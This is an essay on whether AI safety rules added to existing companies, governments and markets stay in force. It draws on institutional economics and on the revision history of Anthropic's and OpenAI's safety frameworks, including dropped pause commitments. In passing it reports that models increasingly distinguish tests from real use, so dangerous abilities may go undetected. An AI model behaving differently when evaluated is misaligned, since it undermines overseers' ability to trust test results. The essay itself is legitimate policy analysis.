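# How durable are AI safety rules added to existing companies, governments and markets?

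## What it means to add safety rules to institutions that keep their power

AI safety rules are requirements meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting outside the control of the people who run them. Companies, legislatures and government agencies have written most of these rules since 2023, and they rarely created new institutions for them. Companies that already trained AI models adopted policies about dangerous ones. Governments that were already seeking AI investment set up small testing institutes, and auditors and insurers began to treat AI as another line of business. For the most part, the same people and organizations continued to own the technology, fund it and decide what to build.

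When nineteenth-century governments sent inspectors into factories but left the same owners in control, they faced the same question of whether safety rules would hold once they became expensive.

### What a frontier developer decides

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer tunes on huge collections of text, images and other data. California legislators needed a definition that a court could apply, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. Under the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The group is small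 because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts.

Developers build an AI system in stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a raw model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine that model by rewarding the answers they want and penalising others. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as filters and a chat window, and put it to use.

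A safety rule may govern the training itself: whether to start a run, how far to push it, when to stop. It may also govern what the company does with a finished model behind its own doors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as launching new training runs. Developers increasingly use their most capable models this way to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

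The last decision is release, either as an online service, which the developer can still change or withdraw, or as downloadable weights, which nobody can recall. Outsiders see this decision best, through customer complaints, researchers' tests and news reports. Internal use produces no such evidence, and Kwon and Casper stress that it comes earlier, since the models a company uses now help shape what it can sell later. A rule that applies only at release therefore takes effect too late to cover that internal use.

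### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework or a law requires extra safeguards. The developer tests a model during training and again before release. If the tests show, for example, that the model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer must take further steps, such as guarding the weights against theft, restricting who may use the model, monitoring what they do with it, or halting work. People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment.

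METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that helped to originate the idea of such frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve included terms for revising them.

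A threshold depends on reliable tests, and testing has become harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit quantitative limits on risk, but most AI safety frameworks describe a level of ability in words, and someone who generally works for the developer has to judge whether a model has reached it. The same report found no established mechanism for validating, before a model is released, the developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

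### Grafted regimes and their hosts

A grafted regime is a set of safety rules added to an existing institution without changing who holds power in it. The term comes from gardening, where a new shoot is joined to old roots. A regime would not be grafted if a parliament gave an independent agency a veto over training runs, or moved a company's voting shares into a trust that managers could not dissolve, because a decision or an asset would pass to someone else. A statute with fines is an intermediate case because it makes a decision more expensive but leaves it with the same person.

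Many of the rules aimed at the most capable AI models are added to the companies that develop them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six governance arrangements and treats developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation at the frontier. The ratings are one person's, and he offers his findings as hypotheses. Under these commitments, the company picks the risks, chooses the tests and judges the results. There is still a decent argument for putting rules inside the company, because its own safety team can have access that no inspector has and can act the same day. But the executives who must order a costly delay also have to answer to investors for it.

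Governments can compel unwilling companies to follow safety rules, which no company policy can do, but they often lack the resources to do so. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most regulators lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models themselves and the staff to match the industry's expertise, so they rely on what developers report or choose to show. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute. By the paper's estimate, major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. When safety rules are added to a government in this way, ministers keep control of the agency and developers keep control of the models.

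In the market, a safety rule is a condition of a deal. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that does not test its models, an auditor can withhold a certificate, and a large customer can ask for test results before signing. None of this requires a new law, and a refusal costs the developer money at once. But the developer usually pays the checker, can look for a more lenient one, and controls what the checker sees. Insurers and customers also need an agreed way to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and external audits of safety frameworks still had no common standard when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026.

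### Four questions about power

An institution's power structure is who owns its assets, who makes its final decisions, who can appoint and dismiss the overseer, and who can rewrite the safety rule.

Larkfield is an invented company that trains frontier models. Its founders and a few investment funds own the shares, and through them the chips and the weights. The chief executive decides when training runs start and end, and can dismiss the safety officer who reviews the tests. The board, which the founders appoint, can amend any company policy by a simple majority. Larkfield adopts a strict rule: if a model in training can give a person with basic biology knowledge significant help in making a known pathogen, training must pause until the company has better protection against theft of the weights. The rule doesn't change who owns the company, who controls training runs, who can dismiss the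 safety officer, or who can amend company policy.

A law can also leave a company largely in control of its own safety rules. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer sets its own thresholds and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Power over a government agency can at least be divided. A minister may be able to dismiss the agency's director, while only a legislature can repeal the statute that created the agency. Where there is no statute, as with the British institute, ministers can both dismiss the director and abolish the institute.

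### Three tests of durability

A rule is durable if its text survives, if the people in charge apply it even when they lose something by doing so, and if it changes what people do.

On the first test, an amendment counts against a rule if it reduces what the rule requires. Revision alone does not, because knowledge of the risks is still growing and a rule nobody could amend would soon be a bad one. The second test can be applied only if there has been an occasion to follow the rule. A duty to pause that no model has ever triggered has no record, good or bad, and compliance when little has tested the rule is weak evidence either way. The third test requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. A company may guard its model weights closely because rivals would like to steal them, whatever its safety policy requires.

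Larkfield's rule could fail without any reader of its website noticing. Suppose the text stays the same for four years, but in the third year a model in training scores just over the rule's threshold while a competitor is weeks from a release. The chief executive asks whether the evaluation measured the right thing. The safety officer, afraid of losing his job, agrees to call the result inconclusive and design a better evaluation, and training continues in the meantime. After seeing this, the research teams plan the next run as if the rule did not exist. The rule has passed the first test and failed the other two. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means adopting a rule on paper while daily work goes on as before.

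Suppose instead that the board openly repeals the pause after eighteen months, before any model has come near the threshold. By then the engineers have built automatic testing into every stage of training and moved the weights to isolated machines. Two large customers have come to expect the test results, and an insurer has written them into its terms. Dropping the tests would now cost more than keeping them, so they stay. The rule has failed the first test of durability and never faced the second, yet it has permanently changed conduct. Larkfield still tests for the danger, which was the cheap part of the rule, but no longer has any duty to stop when it finds it.

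The British institute's testing software is a real case close to this example. Rost says that the software, which anyone can use, would survive the institute's closure, but that without the authority to act on the results, such tools give only partial protection.

### What puts a rule under strain

Competition puts the steadiest pressure on safety rules, because a company that pauses loses time while its rivals keep working. Rost argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, so a company can come under pressure to weaken a rule that nobody there dislikes. The pressure is greater if a company's newest model already speeds up its research, because a rule that keeps staff from using that model delays the next one too.

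Investors also press companies to avoid delays, because they pay for chips and data centres long before a model earns anything, and a late release postpones their return. They can refuse the next round of funding or, with enough votes, replace the directors. But a shareholder who fears a ruinous lawsuit may want a safety rule more than the managers do. Still, Wilkinson and colleagues see strong commercial reasons for companies to resist costly provisions such as capability limits and verification, especially where competition rewards secrecy and speed.

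A new government can undo within weeks measures that ministers or a president adopted without legislation. Repealing a statute takes longer, but a new government can underfund the agency that enforces it. It can also start enforcing a rule that its predecessor did not enforce.

Accidents can strengthen safety rules or weaken them. Political scientists use the term focusing events for rare, highly visible shocks that hold public attention and make it harder for opponents to block change. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to much stricter banking rules. They warn that these opportunities pass as attention fades and interest groups reorganize, and that past crises have not reliably produced good rules. They conclude, from only three case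 studies, that reform after a crisis works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. If that is right, even a weak rule may be worth having before a crisis, because a frightened government will turn to it afterward. But an accident can also destroy a rule by discrediting the inspectors who missed the danger or by leading companies to report less.

### Survival is easier to count than effect

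Anyone can check whether a published safety rule is still in force, but few outsiders can see what effect it has inside a company. A rule can remain in place and do little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of developers' safety work, found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks that still "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. Counting the rules that survive also makes the weakest ones look better than they are, because nobody has a reason to repeal a rule that places no burden on them.

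The record is also short. METR dates the first safety framework to September 2023, and most AI rules are under three years old. According to Kwon and Casper, the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the California and New York laws were signed in September and December of that year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was too early to assess in detail how such laws affect companies' practices or the risks from AI. A law about a year old has had little time to be tested by an election or a slump in investment, even if it has already faced competition and accidents.

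## Why a formal rule can change nothing when power stays where it was

Governments have often passed reforms that left the same people in power, and some of these reforms changed little. The American South is a standard example. After the Civil War ended in 1865, former slaves gained their freedom and the vote, yet the South kept its large plantations and its poorly paid, uneducated farm workers. Landowners had lost a legal right, but they still had land, money and organisation. They used these to stop workers from moving to better jobs, to take away their votes, and to terrorise them. More effective reforms took almost another hundred years.

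In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model cases like this mathematically. They separate formal (de jure) power, which a law, charter or contract gives, from actual (de facto) power, which comes from money, weapons or the ability to organise. When a reform takes formal power away from a strong group, that group has a reason to spend more on actual power, which can cancel the reform's effect.

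### The model step by step

The model has two groups, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens, who can be thought of as landowners and farm workers. In each period the country is either a democracy or not. Its labour market is either competitive, so that workers earn everything they produce, or repressive, so that landowners hold wages down and keep part of the output.

Repression matters far more to one landowner than to one worker. Suppose 1,000 workers each produce one unit of income, repression wastes a tenth of the total, and ten landowners take half of what remains. Each landowner gains 45 units and each worker loses 0.55. A worker who spends money fighting repression pays the whole cost for a very small return. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that if citizens outnumber the elite by enough, only the elite spends anything on influence.

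In every period, each landowner first decides how much to spend on lobbying, bribes, control of a political party or armed men. Chance then determines how well the citizens organise. In a democracy, the citizens also get a fixed amount of extra power, which is what political reform gives them. If the elite has at least as much power as the citizens, it chooses the labour market for that period and the political system for the next. Otherwise, the citizens choose both.

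A landowner keeps spending until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. That return is a slightly better chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, which is this period's profits from repression plus the advantage of starting the next period without democracy. The cost of a unit and the prize are the same with or without democracy, so the last unit must also improve the elite's chances by the same amount in both cases. This happens only if the elite has the same lead over the citizens. In a democracy, landowners therefore spend exactly enough more to offset the extra power democracy gives citizens, and repression is just as likely as it would be without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

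The elite fully cancels the reform's effect only if a unit of spending buys as much power in a democracy as it does elsewhere. If it buys less, the elite makes up only part of its loss, and citizens win more often than they did before the reform.

A stronger reform can backfire. The larger the citizens' advantage in a democracy, the more landowners must spend to hold their ground there, and the more they gain by getting rid of democracy. Where their spending would already cancel the citizens' advantage completely, this added incentive makes them spend more and win more often. If the advantage is large enough, the effect can reverse, with landowners giving up spending and democracy becoming permanent. Even then, Acemoglu and Robinson note, the old pattern may continue if everybody expects it to.

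They also consider a country where the political system is harder to change than economic policy. Democracy can then last a long time while the elite keeps getting the labour market it wants, a pattern they call captured democracy. By the tests in the previous section, the text of such a reform would survive, but it would change very little of what people do.

### A simpler version with numbers

The central idea needs only one powerful party and one rule. Let x be the party's spending on influence, r the strength of the rule, and c the price of a unit of influence. The party gets its way with probability F(x − r), so its chances depend on how far its spending exceeds the strength of the rule. Getting its way is worth V. The party chooses x to make this as large as possible:

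V·F(x − r) − c·x

At the best level of spending, one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

V·f(x − r) = c

Here f is the slope of F, or how much one more unit of spending improves the party's chances. At the party's best level of spending, the slope must also be falling, since otherwise the party would gain by spending more. The strength of the rule, r, appears only in the margin x − r, so V and c fix the party's best margin, and a stronger rule makes the party spend more to reach it.

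Suppose the best margin is 2. With no rule, r is 0 and the party spends 2. After a rule of strength 1, it spends 3, so the margin is still 2 and the outcome is unchanged. If F is a logistic curve, a common S-shaped curve for probabilities, the party gets its way about 88 percent of the time with or without the rule. But it has paid for one more unit of influence, which is reason enough to oppose the rule in advance. A company's opposition to a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule would work.

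At Larkfield, the invented AI developer from the previous section, r might stand for a second safety reviewer who must approve each training run. The spending x would cover managers' time disputing test results, lawyers' search for a looser reading of the threshold, and perhaps lobbying or the election spending that AI developers have taken up.

The result does not hold when something limits the party's spending. With the same logistic curve, c at 1 and V at about 9.5, the best margin is 2. If the party cannot spend more than 2.5, a rule of strength 1 cuts its chance of success from 88 to 82 percent, and a rule of strength 2 cuts it to 62 percent. A legal limit on campaign money would have this effect, and so would a decision made too quickly for anyone to organise against it.

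If the stake V falls by half, the party's best margin drops to about 0.85 and it gets its way about 70 percent of the time. A developer would gain less from an early release if its rivals had to wait too, or if it had to pay for any damage the model caused. Doubling c has the same effect as halving V. A rule could raise c by making safety staff hard to dismiss, since managers would then find them harder to pressure.

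Very strong rules work for another reason, which is that offsetting them would take more spending than the prize is worth. With these numbers, the party offsets every increase in r, keeping the margin at 2, until r reaches a little under 6.4. Beyond that, it stops spending and almost never gets its way. So the failure of several weak rules is poor evidence about what a much stronger one would do.

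Acemoglu and Robinson similarly expect political reform to last if it gives citizens a large advantage, or if it comes with measures that make influence less effective or repression less profitable. Their example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament much more power and came with the abolition of old trading monopolies. In the American South, the vote came without any comparable change in the economy.

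Complete cancellation is an extreme case that depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's assumptions. If each extra unit of influence costs more than the last, the elite offsets only part of the reform. The model also assumes that all members of the elite have the same interests, but one AI developer may welcome a rule that slows its rivals. On the other hand, Acemoglu and Robinson find that a smaller elite spends more and wins more often, and there are only a few frontier developers.

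### What happened when central banks became independent

A government that controls its central bank can have it print money or lend cheaply to political allies, which usually causes inflation. From the late 1980s, many countries passed laws giving their central banks independence. These laws are a good test of whether a formal rule can restrain people who keep their power, because they left the same politicians in charge of everything else and inflation is easy to measure.

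Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, expected central bank independence laws to reduce inflation most in countries with moderate checks on politicians. In their model, a lobby pays a politician for inflationary favours, and the politician weighs the money against citizens' welfare. Independence adds a penalty for causing inflation. If the politician cares little about citizens, a slightly larger payment makes up for the penalty. If he cares a great deal, inflation is already low, so the reform can do little to reduce it. For example, with a penalty of 0.2 and every other quantity set to 1, inflation falls from 1 to 0.8 when the politician gives citizens no weight, and from 0.33 to zero at a weight of 0.4. From a weight of 0.5 upwards, it is zero with or without the reform.

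They tested this on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, covering nearly all the rich industrial democracies and Latin America, along with 13 Asian countries, but no African or formerly communist ones. They sorted the countries by a standard seven-point score for limits on the head of government. Eight had weak limits, 25 medium and 19 strong. They compared each country before and after its reform, allowing for changes that affected all countries in the same year. In their fuller comparisons, they also allowed for the country's inflation over the previous five years.

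Across all 52 countries, central bank independence had no statistically clear effect on inflation. Among the 40 countries that changed their laws, those with medium limits had an estimated fall in inflation of about 24 percentage points in the simplest comparison. That estimate assumes inflation of 58 percent, the sample average, which a few hyperinflations pushed up. At the median rate, the estimated fall was 11 points. Countries with strong limits had no detectable fall. Britain's inflation, for instance, was already low when the Bank of England became independent in 1998.

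The results for countries with weak limits on politicians are the most relevant to grafted regimes, but also the least certain. Most comparisons found no effect, but some found a long-run fall in inflation, and the researchers often could not show that countries with weak and medium limits differed. When they measured institutions by corruption or the rule of law instead, the gap between the two groups shrank. Inflation was also generally higher in the medium group than in the weak one, which their model does not predict. They suggest that politicians with few limits may have had easier ways to reward supporters than printing money.

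They describe all their results as correlations, because governments often adopted independence as part of a wider plan against inflation. Argentina, for example, also tied its currency to the dollar. But in the medium group, inflation was not already falling five years before the reform, so it is less likely that the laws merely followed an existing trend.

When a law successfully stops politicians from rewarding supporters in one way, they can turn to another, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. In Colombia in the 1970s, President Misael Pastrana needed support after a disputed election and had the central bank give easy credit to favoured firms. In the mid-1990s, President Ernesto Samper needed support after the revelation that he had taken money from a drug cartel. The central bank was independent by then, so he raised public-sector pay and military spending instead.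 The bank largely offset the effect on inflation, so its independence worked as intended, but it didn't stop the political favours.

Among countries with medium limits, independence came with an immediate rise in government spending of about 1 percent of national income. This estimate is less reliable than the one for inflation. But the rise could matter because, in the model, the reform can leave citizens worse off if the new way of handing out favours costs them more than the old one.

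A similar shift could happen with AI. A rule that delays the release of a dangerous model makes internal use more attractive to the developer. A rule that covers both release and internal use would make this shift harder.

### How a rule can lose its effect without repeal

Political scientists distinguish four kinds of gradual change in institutions. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, people add new rules while the old ones stay in force. In drift, a rule loses its effect because the world changes and the rule's text does not. In conversion, people use an existing rule or body for a new purpose.

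Layering can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it. Larkfield's board could keep the duty to pause and add an exception for times when a competitor is close to release. The original sentence would still be in the policy, but the company would never have to pause when pausing was costly.

Drift can weaken a rule without anyone deciding to change it. If new methods produce equally dangerous models with less computation, California's computation threshold will cover fewer of the models that worried legislators. People who prefer a weak law then only have to block updates to it.

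Conversion usually depends on who runs the institution. A minister who cannot abolish a testing agency may be able to appoint a director who would rather promote the industry than test it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes a related danger inside government, where a later government can learn which abuses will pass review from the same procedures that keep officials' use of AI lawful.

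Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, explain why such changes are common. Institutions give some people more resources than others, so those who benefit have to keep defending them. Rules also can't cover every case, and someone has to interpret and enforce them. Much gradual change begins when people find new ways to apply a rule without rewriting it.

A rule may also have had little to do with daily work from the start. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of this decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Schools, hospitals and companies adopt the departments and procedures that outsiders expect of a respectable organisation because this brings them trust and funding. Following those procedures closely could get in the way of the work, so staff keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work too carefully, and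 they can do so in good faith.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock found the same problem in whole governments. In *Building State Capability* (2017), they describe how poor countries copy the laws and agencies of effective governments without gaining the ability to do what those agencies do. They call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. Foreign donors often reward the new law or agency itself, so the copying can go on for years without better results.

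Acemoglu and colleagues report that after pressure from an International Monetary Fund mission, Zimbabwe passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation the bank's only goal. But President Robert Mugabe still held power. When he ran out of other ways to pay the army and his main supporters, he turned to printing money, and hyperinflation followed.

### When added rules do change an institution

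Small additions can also transform an institution over time. Mahoney and Thelen's main example is the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. In the early nineteenth century it was a hereditary assembly of aristocrats at the centre of British politics. The Labour Party wanted to abolish it but never did. A Liberal government reduced its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the twentieth century. By 2006 the chamber had become an important defender of civil liberties.

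This is a counterexample to the idea that added rules never matter, but it took about ninety years. The reformers also had power of their own. The Liberals won two elections in 1910 and could threaten to create enough new lords to outvote the existing ones. Mahoney and Thelen argue that people who are weak in one institution may be strong in another and use that strength to change the first. An AI safety team with little influence over its own company might similarly find allies in a legislature or among large customers.

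In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied what happened to reforms that the US Congress had passed to benefit the general public, against the wishes of organised groups. Public attention soon moved on, but the groups that had lost were still there. He concluded that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and if people make investments that depend on the new one.

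Until 1978 a US federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled airline fares and routes and protected existing airlines from competition. Congress removed those controls and then closed the agency, so airlines had no regulator to ask for their old protection. New companies entered the market, and older ones reorganised their routes around large hub airports. Restoring the controls would have disrupted businesses that now depended on competition.

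In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the same committees continued to write tax law and the same lobbyists continued to visit them. Taxpayers in general benefited from a simpler system, but few had enough at stake to defend it, and Congress gradually added new tax breaks. Similarly, a 1996 law was supposed to move farmers away from subsidies tied to crop prices. When prices fell two years later, Congress voted emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored support linked to prices.

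In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, citizens never spend money on influence because each of them gains too little. Unlike the model, Patashnik's cases include reforms that create a constituency, meaning a group that gains from a rule and has the means to defend it. Such a group may well spend money on influence. German social insurance, which the government introduced from above in the 1880s, later gained defenders in this way.

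Most people who benefit from AI safety rules are more like the taxpayers of 1986, since each gets a small reduction in a risk that is hard to see. Companies that sell safety tests gain much more from a law that requires testing, so they have good reason to defend it. They have less reason to defend a duty to stop training when a model fails a test.

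## Developers' own safety frameworks and who may rewrite them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It included a duty to stop training. Within months OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. Anthropic removed its general duty to pause in February 2026, and no law or outsider could prevent it. Yet later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI held back training to their own disadvantage, so a framework's wording does not reliably predict what its developer will do.

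### From a test result to a decision

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, set its main threshold for weapons at a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Staff first checked whether a new model was much more capable than the last one they had fully tested. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation, or six months of accumulated improvements. If the model met either condition, it went through full testing. Testers used a version without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer, and they used the tools a realistic attacker would have.

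The burden of proof lay with the people who wanted to proceed. Staff had to write a report showing that the model was safely below the threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it and apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of filters against misuse and protections against theft of the weights. A second report had to show that these safeguards were good enough.

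Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on both reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults, learned of the decision before the company went ahead, but the policy did not require their consent. The same two people interpreted ambiguous passages in the policy and proposed changes to it, which the board approved after consulting the Trust.

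OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the work similarly. Automated tests come first, then the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" threshold needs them even during development. In hacking, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had.

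Because neither procedure requires an outsider's approval, much depends on the staff who produce the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute about such staff at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that a month earlier the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

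In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the required safety procedures. The company called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government.

The policy set out how Anthropic would keep the promise. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning well before the real danger, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute, and planned to repeat them each time effective compute increased fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the next safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff examined the result. If they concluded that the test had been too cautious, they had to build a new one and amend the policy before training resumed. Anthropic also promised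 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Version 1.0 gave the company little room to use competitors as an excuse. An emergency clause let it loosen the rules substantially if, for instance, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. In ordinary circumstances, a footnote required staff to disregard other companies' language models when judging how much risk a Claude model added. The fact that rival models posed a catastrophic risk did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

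By version 2.2, Anthropic had largely reversed that position. In a new footnote, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Other amendments made the policy easier to comply with. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set had not been designed around the sixfold margin. Version 2.0, in October 2024, doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the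 level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.

Anthropic gave sensible reasons for these changes. It argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks that ASL-3 addressed. It also disclosed its lapses and, in the same versions of its framework, added new thresholds for AI research and advanced weapons work. Still, when it missed a requirement, it responded partly by relaxing that requirement.

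### Version 3.0 and after

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, report that the new version dropped the measure requiring a pause. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but these goals are "not hard commitments".

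Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. The strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

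Its central argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that week, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the dispute and the change.

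Anthropic repealed its commitment to pause, the most demanding part of its old policy, with no public record of ever having applied it. The company's review of that policy mentions no pause. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 at what it called a reasonable cost, and it conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals did not, had not yet arisen. But its models were getting closer to one of the policy's thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior researcher, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The timing does not prove that the threshold prompted the rewrite.

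Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

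Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. The 2023 policy would still have required a pause in that situation, which is when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

Some amendments have strengthened outside checks. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and veto the company's choice of reviewers. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors are already imposing similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But version 3.4 reduced the number of employees entitled to read the reports in full. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

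The company still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it has built. The cheaper part of its policy has lasted longer, as it did at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that repealed its pause and kept its tests.

### Exceptions for a rival's release

OpenAI adopted a similar exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own in the same area. First it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

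Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a competitor at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. The conditions keep competition from driving safeguards to zero, but they let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standard. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

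Fortune (2025) reported that under the same revision OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable protections, after previously ruling out any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The old limit already applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change was partly one of wording. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, relying instead on its usage rules and monitoring to deal with political manipulation.

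Google DeepMind's revision of February 2025 likewise warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Why a promise by one developer is fragile

A simple game shows why developers want these exceptions. Two developers each have a new model whose safeguards are not ready, and each can release it or hold it back. The numbers are each company's benefit, excluding any harm to the public.

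| Developer A | Developer B | Benefit to A and B | With a penalty of 2 for releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Releases | Holds | 4 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Holds | Releases | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Releases | Releases | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Without a penalty, A does better by releasing, whatever B does. If B holds, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B releases, A gets 2 instead of 1. B has the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both release and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding. A promise by A to hold does not change these payoffs. If A keeps it, B still does better by releasing, and A gets 1.

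Now suppose an outside authority charges either company a penalty of 2 for releasing. If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 2 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding and nothing by releasing. Holding is now better by 1 in both cases, and if both companies hold, neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, while a penalty below 1 would leave both companies releasing.

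The penalty has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A holds, B releases, and A gets a payoff of 1, which is the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid. A company also cannot reliably impose the penalty on itself, because the board that created it could cancel it when it falls due.

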